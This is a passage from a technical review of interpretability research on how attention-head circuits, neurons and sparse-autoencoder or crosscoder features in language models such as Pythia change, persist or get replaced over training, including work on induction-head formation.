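| Preference for the right name (difference in logits) | −0.75 | 3.79 |
| Change in that preference when noise replaces the activation at the second mention of the repeated name | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| Attention from head 8.9 to that second mention | 0.9% | 93.4% |

Information at the second mention therefore pushed the model towards the wrong name early in training and towards the right one later. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the early error to 21 of the model's 144 heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages over prompts without a repeated name shifted the model's preference by 0.80 towards the right name. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' output changed to match, so the heads were copying the repeated name.

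Head 8.9 suppresses the repeated name in the finished model but barely attended to it at step 2,000. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model moved the preference from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B.

The early model was therefore copying, which caused its errors, rather than running a weak version of the final circuit. Someone who tested it only for the final template would have found a missing part but not the copying. This is compatible with the stability that Tigges and colleagues found after the circuit had formed, but it counts against their suggestion that an analysis at one point in training can tell us about earlier phases. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 models, in OLMo-1B and on Greater-Than, but do not claim that the same mechanism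 causes all of them.

### Self-repair as a possible explanation

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may be part of the reason performance does not drop when a name mover stops copying names, but they did not test this. In self-repair, other components compensate for an ablated one in the same run of the model, without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function.

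Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Heads were ablated one at a time in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. LayerNorm may have accounted for 30% of it. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and LayerNorm divides by a quantity proportional to that length, so everything that remains gets larger.

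The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a strong example of backup heads compensating for ablated ones. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Ablating the eight backup name movers as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the individual effects of all 11 heads. To show that the backups were responsible for the compensation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while keeping the outputs of the heads their method had identified at their normal values, and the margin fell sharply.

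Backup heads are hard to find in an undisturbed model. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by EAP-IG, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head only 58% of the time, little better than chance. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find their circuits, so a head that seems to join a circuit late in training may already have been a working backup for some time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a component that was already opposing the ablated one. They varied the strength λ of a component's signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A downstream unit's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

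contribution = a + γλ

If a is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is absent. Ablating the signal would make the unit look like a new helper, although it follows the same rule in both cases. The main tests used true and false statements in four language models. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

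Either kind of compensation could reduce the effect of losing a name mover during training and give later updates time to strengthen another head. These experiments show that trained models can compensate for sudden damage, but not that the compensating heads become permanent replacements. Researchers could test this directly by ablating head 4.6 of Pythia-160M shortly before the 30-billion-token mark and checking whether the heads that compensate are the ones that later take over.

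### Changing heads and persistent neurons

The clearest confirmation that heads are replaced comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They followed subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. Their sentences come in pairs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Let G be the model's average preference for the right verb, expressed as the logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. They tested components with two measures:

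necessity = (G − G₁) / G

sufficiency = (G − G₂) / (G − G₃)

Here G₁ is the preference after mean ablation of the component, and G₂ is the preference after patching in its activation from the paired sentence. G₃ is the preference for the original verb when the model reads the paired sentence. Sufficiency is 100% if patching the component changes the prediction as much as changing the subject does.

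All the models had learned agreement by step 2,000, when the median accuracy of the 410-million-parameter models was 96.9%, compared with 91.7% at the end of training. The heads that carried the subject's number to the verb position changed during training. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 accounted for almost all of this transfer at first. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important and remained so, while head 15.2 kept a smaller share. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end. Interventions confirmed that both the old and the new heads carried the number, so this is stronger evidence of replacement than the copying scores in the earlier study.

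The neurons at the subject's position were more persistent. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that reached 50% on both measures. In Pythia-1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 had been among the 42, and 18 were still in the group at the end of training. The neurons continued to help represent the subject's number, but path patching showed that their signals increasingly travelled through head 13.7 as it replaced head 15.7 in the next step of the circuit.

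Groups of neurons also shrank in most of the 410-million-parameter models. In the two exceptions, the group grew again when a spike in the training loss disrupted the run.

### Thousands of neurons that never settle

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found much less persistence in larger sets of neurons. The study used 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, taken between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam compared the neurons' responses to the keyword in its grammatical role with their responses to the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. The 7,373 neurons (5%) with the largest difference were the construct's carriers.

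This study has a baseline for measurement noise, which most studies of this kind lack. Two sets of prompts drawn in the same way at one checkpoint gave carrier sets that differed by 16%. Beyond this baseline, another 40% of carriers changed between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart after 84 billion tokens, and another 30% still changed between such checkpoints late in training. No construct's carriers settled. In simulations, the method detected an abrupt settling after 84 billion tokens 99% of the time, but it could have missed a gradual one after about 500 billion.

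Wilam could test how carriers affected behaviour for 16 constructs whose grammar strongly constrains the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". For most of these constructs, the model's loss was flat after the first 4% of training. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the loss by 0.40 nats (the usual unit of loss) more than removing a random set of neurons did. Removing the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model therefore depended mainly on the current carriers.

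Of the neurons that left a construct's set, 57% later returned, while only 17% of similar neurons outside the set at the same time later joined it. Wilam describes the current set as a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable neurons. The study's best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and training moves among them.

These results may be compatible with those of Yao and colleagues, who selected a few dozen neurons by their effect on one verb choice. A small stable core could exist inside a much larger, changing set. The carriers kept changing even when Wilam narrowed the set to the top 1%, which still included almost 1,500 neurons. Removing the old carriers had only a weak effect, which is some evidence against a stable core, although the test included only 14 constructs and its uncertainty range extends to 0.42 nats.

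### Facts and semantic roles

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied how OLMo-7B recalls facts such as the capital of Canada. They classified attention heads by which tokens they helped predict. Heads that contributed across whole sentences were fairly stable, while those specific to the answers changed most. The answer-specific heads in the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2. That checkpoint came at 838 billion tokens and the final model at 2.7 trillion, so the low overlap reflects a long stretch of training. This overlap compares the same model at different times, unlike the declining circuit reuse in OLMo-2-1B, which was measured across prompts.

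MLP blocks seemed more stable than heads, but Hakimi and colleagues point out that a block contains so many neurons that it is likely to count as general whatever its neurons do. They did not test whether a new head did the same job as the one it replaced, so their results support the claim that the heads in a circuit change during training but leave open whether their roles persist.

In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) found almost the opposite pattern, with stable components and unstable performance. Their prompts varied the role of the missing word: "delivered the package to the" calls for a goal such as "office", while "delivered the package with the" calls for an instrument such as "truck". They extracted the 200 highest-scoring edges at each checkpoint of Pythia-1B. They counted a circuit as consolidated once its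 most important nodes overlapped by at least 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints. Of the four semantic roles they report in detail, three had consolidated circuits by step 5,000, and the fourth, the beneficiary of an action, had one at step 50,000.

However, how well these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour fluctuated, most of all for the beneficiary role. A stable list of components therefore does not show that the function is stable. The fixed limit of 200 edges may also have left out more of the mechanism at some checkpoints than at others. The consolidation test is lenient, because two sets of 20 nodes that share 15 have an overlap of 0.6. Five nodes could change at every checkpoint and the circuit would still count as consolidated.

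### After pretraining

Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining and seems to preserve more. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) took the circuit that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box, tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, and found that fine-tuning had improved the existing mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed circuits during fine-tuning on mathematical tasks and found that they changed less as training went on. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to their numbers in the initial circuit, so a list of heads can look stable while the connections between them change.

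Even after pretraining, tracking a head by its position can be misleading. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined how often models give in to a cue that points to a particular answer letter. At each of 15 checkpoints from five models, the study picked the head that attended most to the cue within a fixed band of layers. This head's attention to the cued letter had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the model gave in. When the study instead chose the head once in the pretrained model and kept it for later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47 over ten checkpoints. The 0.96 correlation mostly reflects the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned models, so it is weaker evidence about gradual changes within a single run.

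## Features followed through training

Unlike an attention head, a feature cannot be identified by its layer and index, so tracking one through training requires deciding which of its properties must stay the same. The three methods in use differ in which properties they hold fixed.

The simplest way to follow features through training is to apply one sparse autoencoder (SAE) to every checkpoint as a fixed dictionary. This assumes that a feature keeps its direction. If the direction changes during training, the SAE latent stops tracking the feature, although the model may still represent it.

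Researchers can instead train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and then match the latents, usually by firing pattern. This allows a feature's direction to change between checkpoints, but it relies on each new SAE learning a latent for every feature still present in the model.

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. If hₜ is the activation on some token at checkpoint t, the crosscoder computes

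z = σ(Σₜ Eₜ hₜ + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜ z + cₜ

Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but all of them share the latent activations z. A latent therefore has one firing pattern for all of training and a separate direction at each checkpoint. The sparsity penalty grows with the length of the latent's decoder vector, so training shrinks that vector at checkpoints where the latent does not help the reconstruction. Researchers use this length, the decoder norm, to measure how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. Researchers using this measure assume that a feature fires on the same tokens throughout training.

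### One dictionary applied to every checkpoint

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. The inputs were about 26,000 exam questions, and only one of the SAE's 512 latents could fire on each question. They kept the latents with reliable automatic labels, such as "applications of Newton's laws", and counted how many of these concepts were active at each checkpoint.

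Fewer than 3% of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. The share rose by 17.5 percentage points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points by step 30,000, and then rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the fall reflects either a reorganisation of the features or a period of less effective training.

If it was a reorganisation, the curve is a poor record of when the model acquired each concept. The curve measures how well the dictionary from the end of training fits each earlier checkpoint, and that dictionary would miss any concept that the checkpoint represented in a different direction.

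A fixed dictionary is safer when training changes the model only a little. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For each layer studied, they trained one SAE on pooled activations from the original model and its later checkpoints, so the dictionary did not favour either end of training. Over 13 checkpoints, only about ten latents changed substantially, and the largest drift, measured as the change in a latent's mean activation, rose from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27.

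The latents that grew stronger mostly marked formatting, such as the breaks between steps of a solution. Adding their directions to the original model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the directions already had much the same causal role before the training. But the method cannot measure rotation, because the pooled SAE gives each latent a single direction. If a feature had rotated, one latent would have weakened while another grew.

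### One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 latents on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

Some latents were present in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token emerged between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents for repeated sequences mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000, later than the phase change in which induction heads usually form.

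Ge and colleagues counted a latent as present at a checkpoint if its decoder norm was above 0.3. Most emergent latents were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints come at step 1,000 or later, so a latent that emerges at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 66% of all checkpoints. If it is present at more than 60%, it lasted almost to the end of training.

One study checked that the decoder norm tracks a feature's presence by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether a latent fires. The probes made more errors where the norm was lower, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norm therefore reflects how easily a linear probe can read the feature from the activations, though not whether the model uses it.

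On average, an emergent latent's direction before step 1,000 was nearly orthogonal to its direction afterward. The directions then turned more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from shortly after step 1,000. The early turn may be less significant than it looks, because most of these latents barely exist before step 1,000 and have no established direction. The slower turning is better evidence that existing features drift, and it is also a reason to distrust a dictionary from the final checkpoint when researchers apply it to much earlier ones.

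A crosscoder can split one feature into several latents that exist at different times in training. In the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, three latents fired on long stretches of repeated text, each during a separate period of training. Ge and colleagues looked for latents with similar directions in dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 latents. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented the concept at any checkpoint, whatever the size of the dictionary, but larger dictionaries divided the concept's history among more latents.

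A latent's lifetime therefore depends partly on a number the researcher chooses. Ge and colleagues describe such splits as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often. They suggest the firing patterns changed slightly during training. If so, whether one feature survived or a similar one replaced it depends on how much change in firing pattern we allow.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on weights instead of activations, using the model's output matrix, which has one row per token and converts the final residual stream into token scores. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the latents peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. Ge and colleagues found nearly the same trends with half as many checkpoints, but they dropped every other one and so still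 covered the earliest steps.

### When a feature matters to the output

A model may represent a feature without relying on it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured how much models relied on features for subject–verb agreement. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on two or three checkpoints at a time, from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about 1 billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or in the model's activations.

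A latent's indirect effect (IE) is the drop in the model's preference for the right verb when researchers set the latent's activation to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated it with integrated gradients and compared two checkpoints by the relative indirect effect:

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 0 means that the latent mattered only at the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 that it mattered only at the second. With three checkpoints, each gets its share of the total. These are four of the latents from Pythia-1B:

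| What the latent responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Many of the 100 most important latents mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens. Others mattered at only one of the two, although accuracy stayed level in between. Ge and colleagues saw similar turnover in Pythia-160M, where three latents that mark phrases like "near the desk" were each the most important one for agreement at different times. As with attention heads, performance can stay the same while the parts behind it change. The "man" latent lost its importance and later regained it, so a feature that doesn't matter at one checkpoint may matter again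 later.

In BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, early latents were often specific to one language, while many later ones covered several. One early latent, for example, detected the main verb in English. Bayazit and colleagues describe this change as features merging. A crosscoder would tend to show such a merger as several latents fading and a new one emerging, because a latent's firing pattern cannot widen during training.

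RelIE ignores the sign of an effect. A latent that lowers the preference for the right verb by 0.2 at one checkpoint and raises it by 0.2 at the next gets a value of 0.5, the same as a latent whose effect stayed constant. Dahiya and Blondin found such a reversal for the repeated name in IOI.

A low indirect effect early in training is also hard to interpret. He and colleagues found that by step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. They found a similar early gap in Pythia-1B. The checkpoint at 1 billion tokens comes at about the same step, so a feature with no effect there may already have been present before the output matrix could use it.

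Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with an L1 penalty, which is a further weakness. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that this penalty can make a latent look specific to one model when both models represent the feature. In the worst case, a model fine-tuned for reasoning, 98.3% of the latents that an L1 crosscoder marked as specific were false positives. RelIE has the same problem, because a latent whose decoder vector has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint also has no indirect effect there. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which should make the error less common.

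### Separate dictionaries and a possible lasting core

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of latents forms early, lasts through training and accounts for much of the model's function. They used seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to the final step, 143,000, and trained a separate TopK SAE for each of four layers at each checkpoint. They paired latents from neighbouring checkpoints one-to-one and accepted a pair if the correlation r between their activations on 20,000 tokens was at least 0.5. An unbroken chain of accepted pairs is a lineage.

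Small changes can add up along such a chain. Suppose three latents each fire on 100 tokens, always with the same strength. If the first and second share 51 tokens, and so do the second and third, both pairs pass, but the first and third may share only two.

In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest-firing quarter of latents at step 1,000 had lineages that reached the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest-firing quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Stecher and colleagues also defined a persistent group of latents, whose lineages were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. This group had 51 latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

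To test how much the models depend on this group, they replaced each latent's activation with its average, in all four layers at once. For comparison, they did the same to two other groups of about the same size. One contained broad latents, whose firing patterns include those of many others, but with shorter lineages. The other contained narrow latents, whose firing patterns include no others, matched for layer and firing rate. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, beyond what the SAEs' reconstruction errors cause, with 95% intervals.

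| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Matched narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent latents did the most damage in both models. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the persistent and non-persistent groups overlap, and Stecher and colleagues do not give an interval for the difference between them. The difference is clear in Pythia-410M, but there removing the matched narrow latents did more damage than removing the broad, non-persistent ones, so breadth does not explain importance in the way it appears to in the smaller model. Stecher and colleagues also emphasise that removing the persistent latents in Pythia-160M did about 91 times as much damage as removing the narrow ones. That ratio means little,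 because the damage from removing the narrow ones is indistinguishable from zero. The ratio in Pythia-410M is about 2.

Persistence alone does not make a latent important either. Of the 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M, 19 had unclear labels, and many of these responded to encoding errors or fragments of East Asian characters. Removing only these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which include detectors for word endings and connectives, raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). This seems to support the objection that the effect is only about tokenisation, although Stecher and colleagues present it as an answer to that objection.

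Other results follow partly from how the researchers selected the persistent latents. They report that stricter definitions of persistence strengthen the case for an early core, since the share of persistent latents already present at step 1,000 rises from 73% to 100%. But a latent can be stable at all six checkpoints only if it is present at the first, step 1,000.

The same problem affects their finding that firing patterns settle before directions do. By step 1,000, the latents in the group had firing patterns close to their final ones, while their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. The matching rule nearly guaranteed this result, because it required similar firing patterns and ignored directions. A group chosen for steady directions might have shown directions settling first. The evidence that the directions changed is stronger. Replacing these latents' directions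 in the final SAEs with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the latents did.

The survival rates are also hard to reconcile with the size of the group. About 3,200 latents were active in Pythia-160M at step 1,000, so a 43% survival rate in the top quarter would leave about 340 lineages at the end of training. Each of these should have been stable at all six checkpoints, but only 37 latents were. An appendix gives further criteria for the group, such as a high position in the hierarchy, which may explain part of the gap. If so, the group of about 50 contains only some of the latents that persisted.

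### Separating drift from seed noise

A latent can lose its match because the model changed or just because the new SAE had a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that changing the seed alone left about a quarter of latents unmatched in a frozen GPT-2.

A single failure of this kind ends a lineage, and there are five transitions between step 1,000 and the end of training. If the probability of a match is p at each transition, a latent survives all five with probability p⁵. A p of 0.845 gives a survival rate of 43%, and a p of 0.36 gives 0.6%. The 72-fold difference in survival between broad and narrow latents therefore requires broad ones to be only a little over twice as likely to have a match at each transition.

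Seed noise alone could produce a difference of that size, since some latents in the frozen GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run and others in almost none. The stable latents also fired more often and mattered more. Stecher and colleagues attribute the same pattern to a latent's history in training. Gerasimov and colleagues also matched latents between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 and found that most of the matches involved latents that were stable across seeds, so matching between checkpoints probably favours stable latents too.

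The noise may be worse in Stecher and colleagues' SAEs, which were each trained on at most about 256,000 activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of SAE training, the share of unstable latents was still falling at 10 million activations, their shortest run. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds and found that the number of persistent latents varied by no more than 12%, but this doesn't show that the same latents would persist each time.

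A same-checkpoint baseline would separate the two causes. Researchers would train two SAEs with different seeds on one checkpoint and match their latents by the same rule they use between checkpoints. If 75% of latents have a match on the same checkpoint and 60% have one on the next, and the two kinds of loss are independent, then 60/75, or 80%, of the latents survived the change in the model. Drift would then account for a 20% loss, not the 40% in the raw comparison. Broad and narrow latents need separate baselines because their noise differs. Wilam's study of neurons in a code model included such a baseline, but the study by Stecher and colleagues did not.

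Crosscoders remove the matching step, but their training also depends on a random seed. Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs with three seeds, and all three reconstructed the activations well. A claim about a particular latent's lifetime also requires that the latent have the same history when the crosscoder is trained with a different seed, and good reconstruction does not show this.

In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that the number of active SAE latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Training the final SAE on ten times as much data added only one active latent. Between the same two steps, the largest activation in the residual stream at that layer fell from 108 to 15, and the number of dimensions the stream effectively used fell from 84 to 28. These two measurements don't depend on an SAE, so the model itself had clearly changed, although its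 overall loss kept improving. The model may have lost the features, or it may have begun to represent them in a form that this kind of SAE cannot separate.

### Features that move between layers

If a model starts to represent a feature in a different layer, a method that tracks only the original layer will record the feature as lost. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares latents across all 12 layers of a small image classifier and across 300 epochs (passes through the training images).

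They scored each latent at every other layer and epoch in two ways and kept the higher score. The first method applied the latent's original SAE unchanged. The second searched the SAE trained separately at that layer and epoch for the latent with the most similar firing pattern. The fixed SAE can miss a feature that has rotated, and the separate SAE may have failed to learn it, so a feature seems to disappear only when both methods miss it.

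Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and more of this movement was towards earlier layers than deeper ones. Where migration was strongest, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. Features in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers.

Keeping the higher score makes false disappearances rarer but false survivals more likely, because the best of 960 candidate latents will often look somewhat similar by chance. Järve and colleagues also set a separate cut-off for each latent, at half its best score anywhere else in the network or in training. A latent whose best score was only 0.2 would count as present wherever it scored above 0.1. The lifetimes they report can therefore include stretches in which the resemblance was very weak.

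## Small models trained to study abrupt changes

Studies of existing checkpoints can show that a head changed its role, but rarely why. A researcher who trains a small model can alter the training, for instance by removing some of the data or holding part of the network fixed, and check whether the change still happens. Most of these experiments study induction heads, which form abruptly and can do so in a model with only two layers.

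### The induction-head phase change

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers during training. They counted a head as an induction head only if it completed repeated sequences of random tokens, which excludes heads that have only memorised common phrases.

They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump then. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

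The exception makes sense, because an induction head chooses a position according to the token before it, and a head in the first layer has no information about that token. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to supply it. An attention head compares the current position with a key vector k from each earlier position. In the modified models, each head could mix in the key from one position back:

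k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without it. The timing of the transition therefore depends on how easily the architecture can implement the mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads in small attention-only models at many checkpoints. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. This is strong evidence that induction heads as a group keep their role in these models. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models, and they point out that much could change inside a model while its in-context learning score stays constant.

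### Why the change is abrupt

An induction circuit needs several parts, each of little use without the others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, showed that this can make gradual learning look sudden. In the simplest version of their mathematical example, three numbers a, b and c must multiply to 1, and the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. This rate is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1 and about 0.22 when they reach 0.5. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops steeply. If b and c are already correct, a approaches its target smoothly from the start.

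They looked for such parts in a real network by training two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences. Each sequence had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query image from one of the two classes. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to read the answer from the context. During training, the researchers "clamped" chosen activations, meaning that they overwrote them with the values a finished component would produce.

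Clamping revealed three parts that interact:

1. First-layer heads attend to the previous token and copy it forward.
2. The induction head matches the query to what those heads copied.
3. The induction head copies the matching label to the output.

When the researchers supplied the first two parts, the model learned the third without a phase change. Training with more image classes delayed the matching, and training with more labels delayed the copying. Either one delayed the whole phase change. A sudden drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that any one component changed suddenly.

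These networks had eight heads in the second layer, and many became induction heads. With only the strongest head left active, a network reached about 98% accuracy, and it did equally well with only the other seven. When the researchers left just one second-layer head active throughout training, the network learned more slowly but still learned the task, whichever head they chose. The mechanism needs at least one induction head in the second layer, but it could be any of the eight.

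Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that training a simplified transformer on their task can move its weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model. In experiments, only three of these grew large, corresponding to attending to the preceding item, matching the query and outputting the label. If only these three can change, they always emerge in the same order. The proofs assume that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the entire data distribution. Because the model has one head per layer, the analysis also does not cover which of several heads would take on each role.

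### Predicting the timing and tracing the data

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a fixed property of transformers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per update (B) and the number of tokens per sequence (C). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

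tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences per update, it gives about 410 million tokens but only about 780 updates. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size did not significantly improve the prediction. If two models of different sizes form induction heads at the same point, the reason may therefore be that they share these two settings.

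Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many stretches of training text contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made induction heads form faster once they started, but did not significantly change when they started. When only 30% of stretches had such pairs, no induction heads formed within the billion tokens of training.

The effect of context length depends on the task. In the natural text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the transition came after fewer updates when sequences were longer. Muşat and colleagues proved that in their setting the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length. The results probably differ because a longer natural text contains more repetitions to learn from, whereas Muşat and colleagues' model answers one query per sequence and a longer context adds more wrong answers.

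Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to individual training samples in Pythia models from 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated the influence of a sample z on a head as

influence = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here f measures the head's behaviour on test sequences, L(z) is the model's loss on the sample, and H is an approximation to the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradients are taken with respect to the head's own weights only. The result estimates how f would change if the sample were given slightly more weight in training.

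The researchers then retrained the models to test these estimates. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings.

The heads formed abruptly, although the influential samples were spread evenly over the analysed part of training. When Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, influential samples from earlier or later steps worked better than random ones. Induction scores kept rising even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window. The abrupt change therefore did not depend on special data arriving at the right moment. Ordinary repetition, supplied steadily during training, could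 produce it if the parts of the circuit reinforce one another, as in the example with three numbers.

Training samples that influenced one induction head in Pythia-14M also tended to influence the others, and adding or removing those samples changed the other heads too. Models trained with the samples added or removed eventually reached similar induction scores. The samples seem to promote induction in general rather than one particular head.

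### The same heads in a new strategy

In these experiments, induction heads form and then remain useful. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied in-context learning that appears and later disappears. They again trained two-layer attention-only transformers, with eight heads per layer, on sequences of two labelled images and a query image. This time each of the 12,800 image classes kept the same label throughout training, and the context always included another image from the query's class. The model could therefore read the answer from the context or memorise the labels.

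The researchers used four sets of test sequences to tell these strategies apart:

| Test set | Change from the training sequences | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The two labels are replaced by 0 and 1 | Reading the pairing from the context |
| In-weights learning | Neither the query's class nor its label is in the context | Recalling the label from the weights alone |
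| Context-constrained in-weights learning | The right label is in the context, but next to an image of another class | Using a memorised pairing to choose between the labels in the context |
| Flip | The two labels in the context are swapped | Following the context instead of the memorised pairing |

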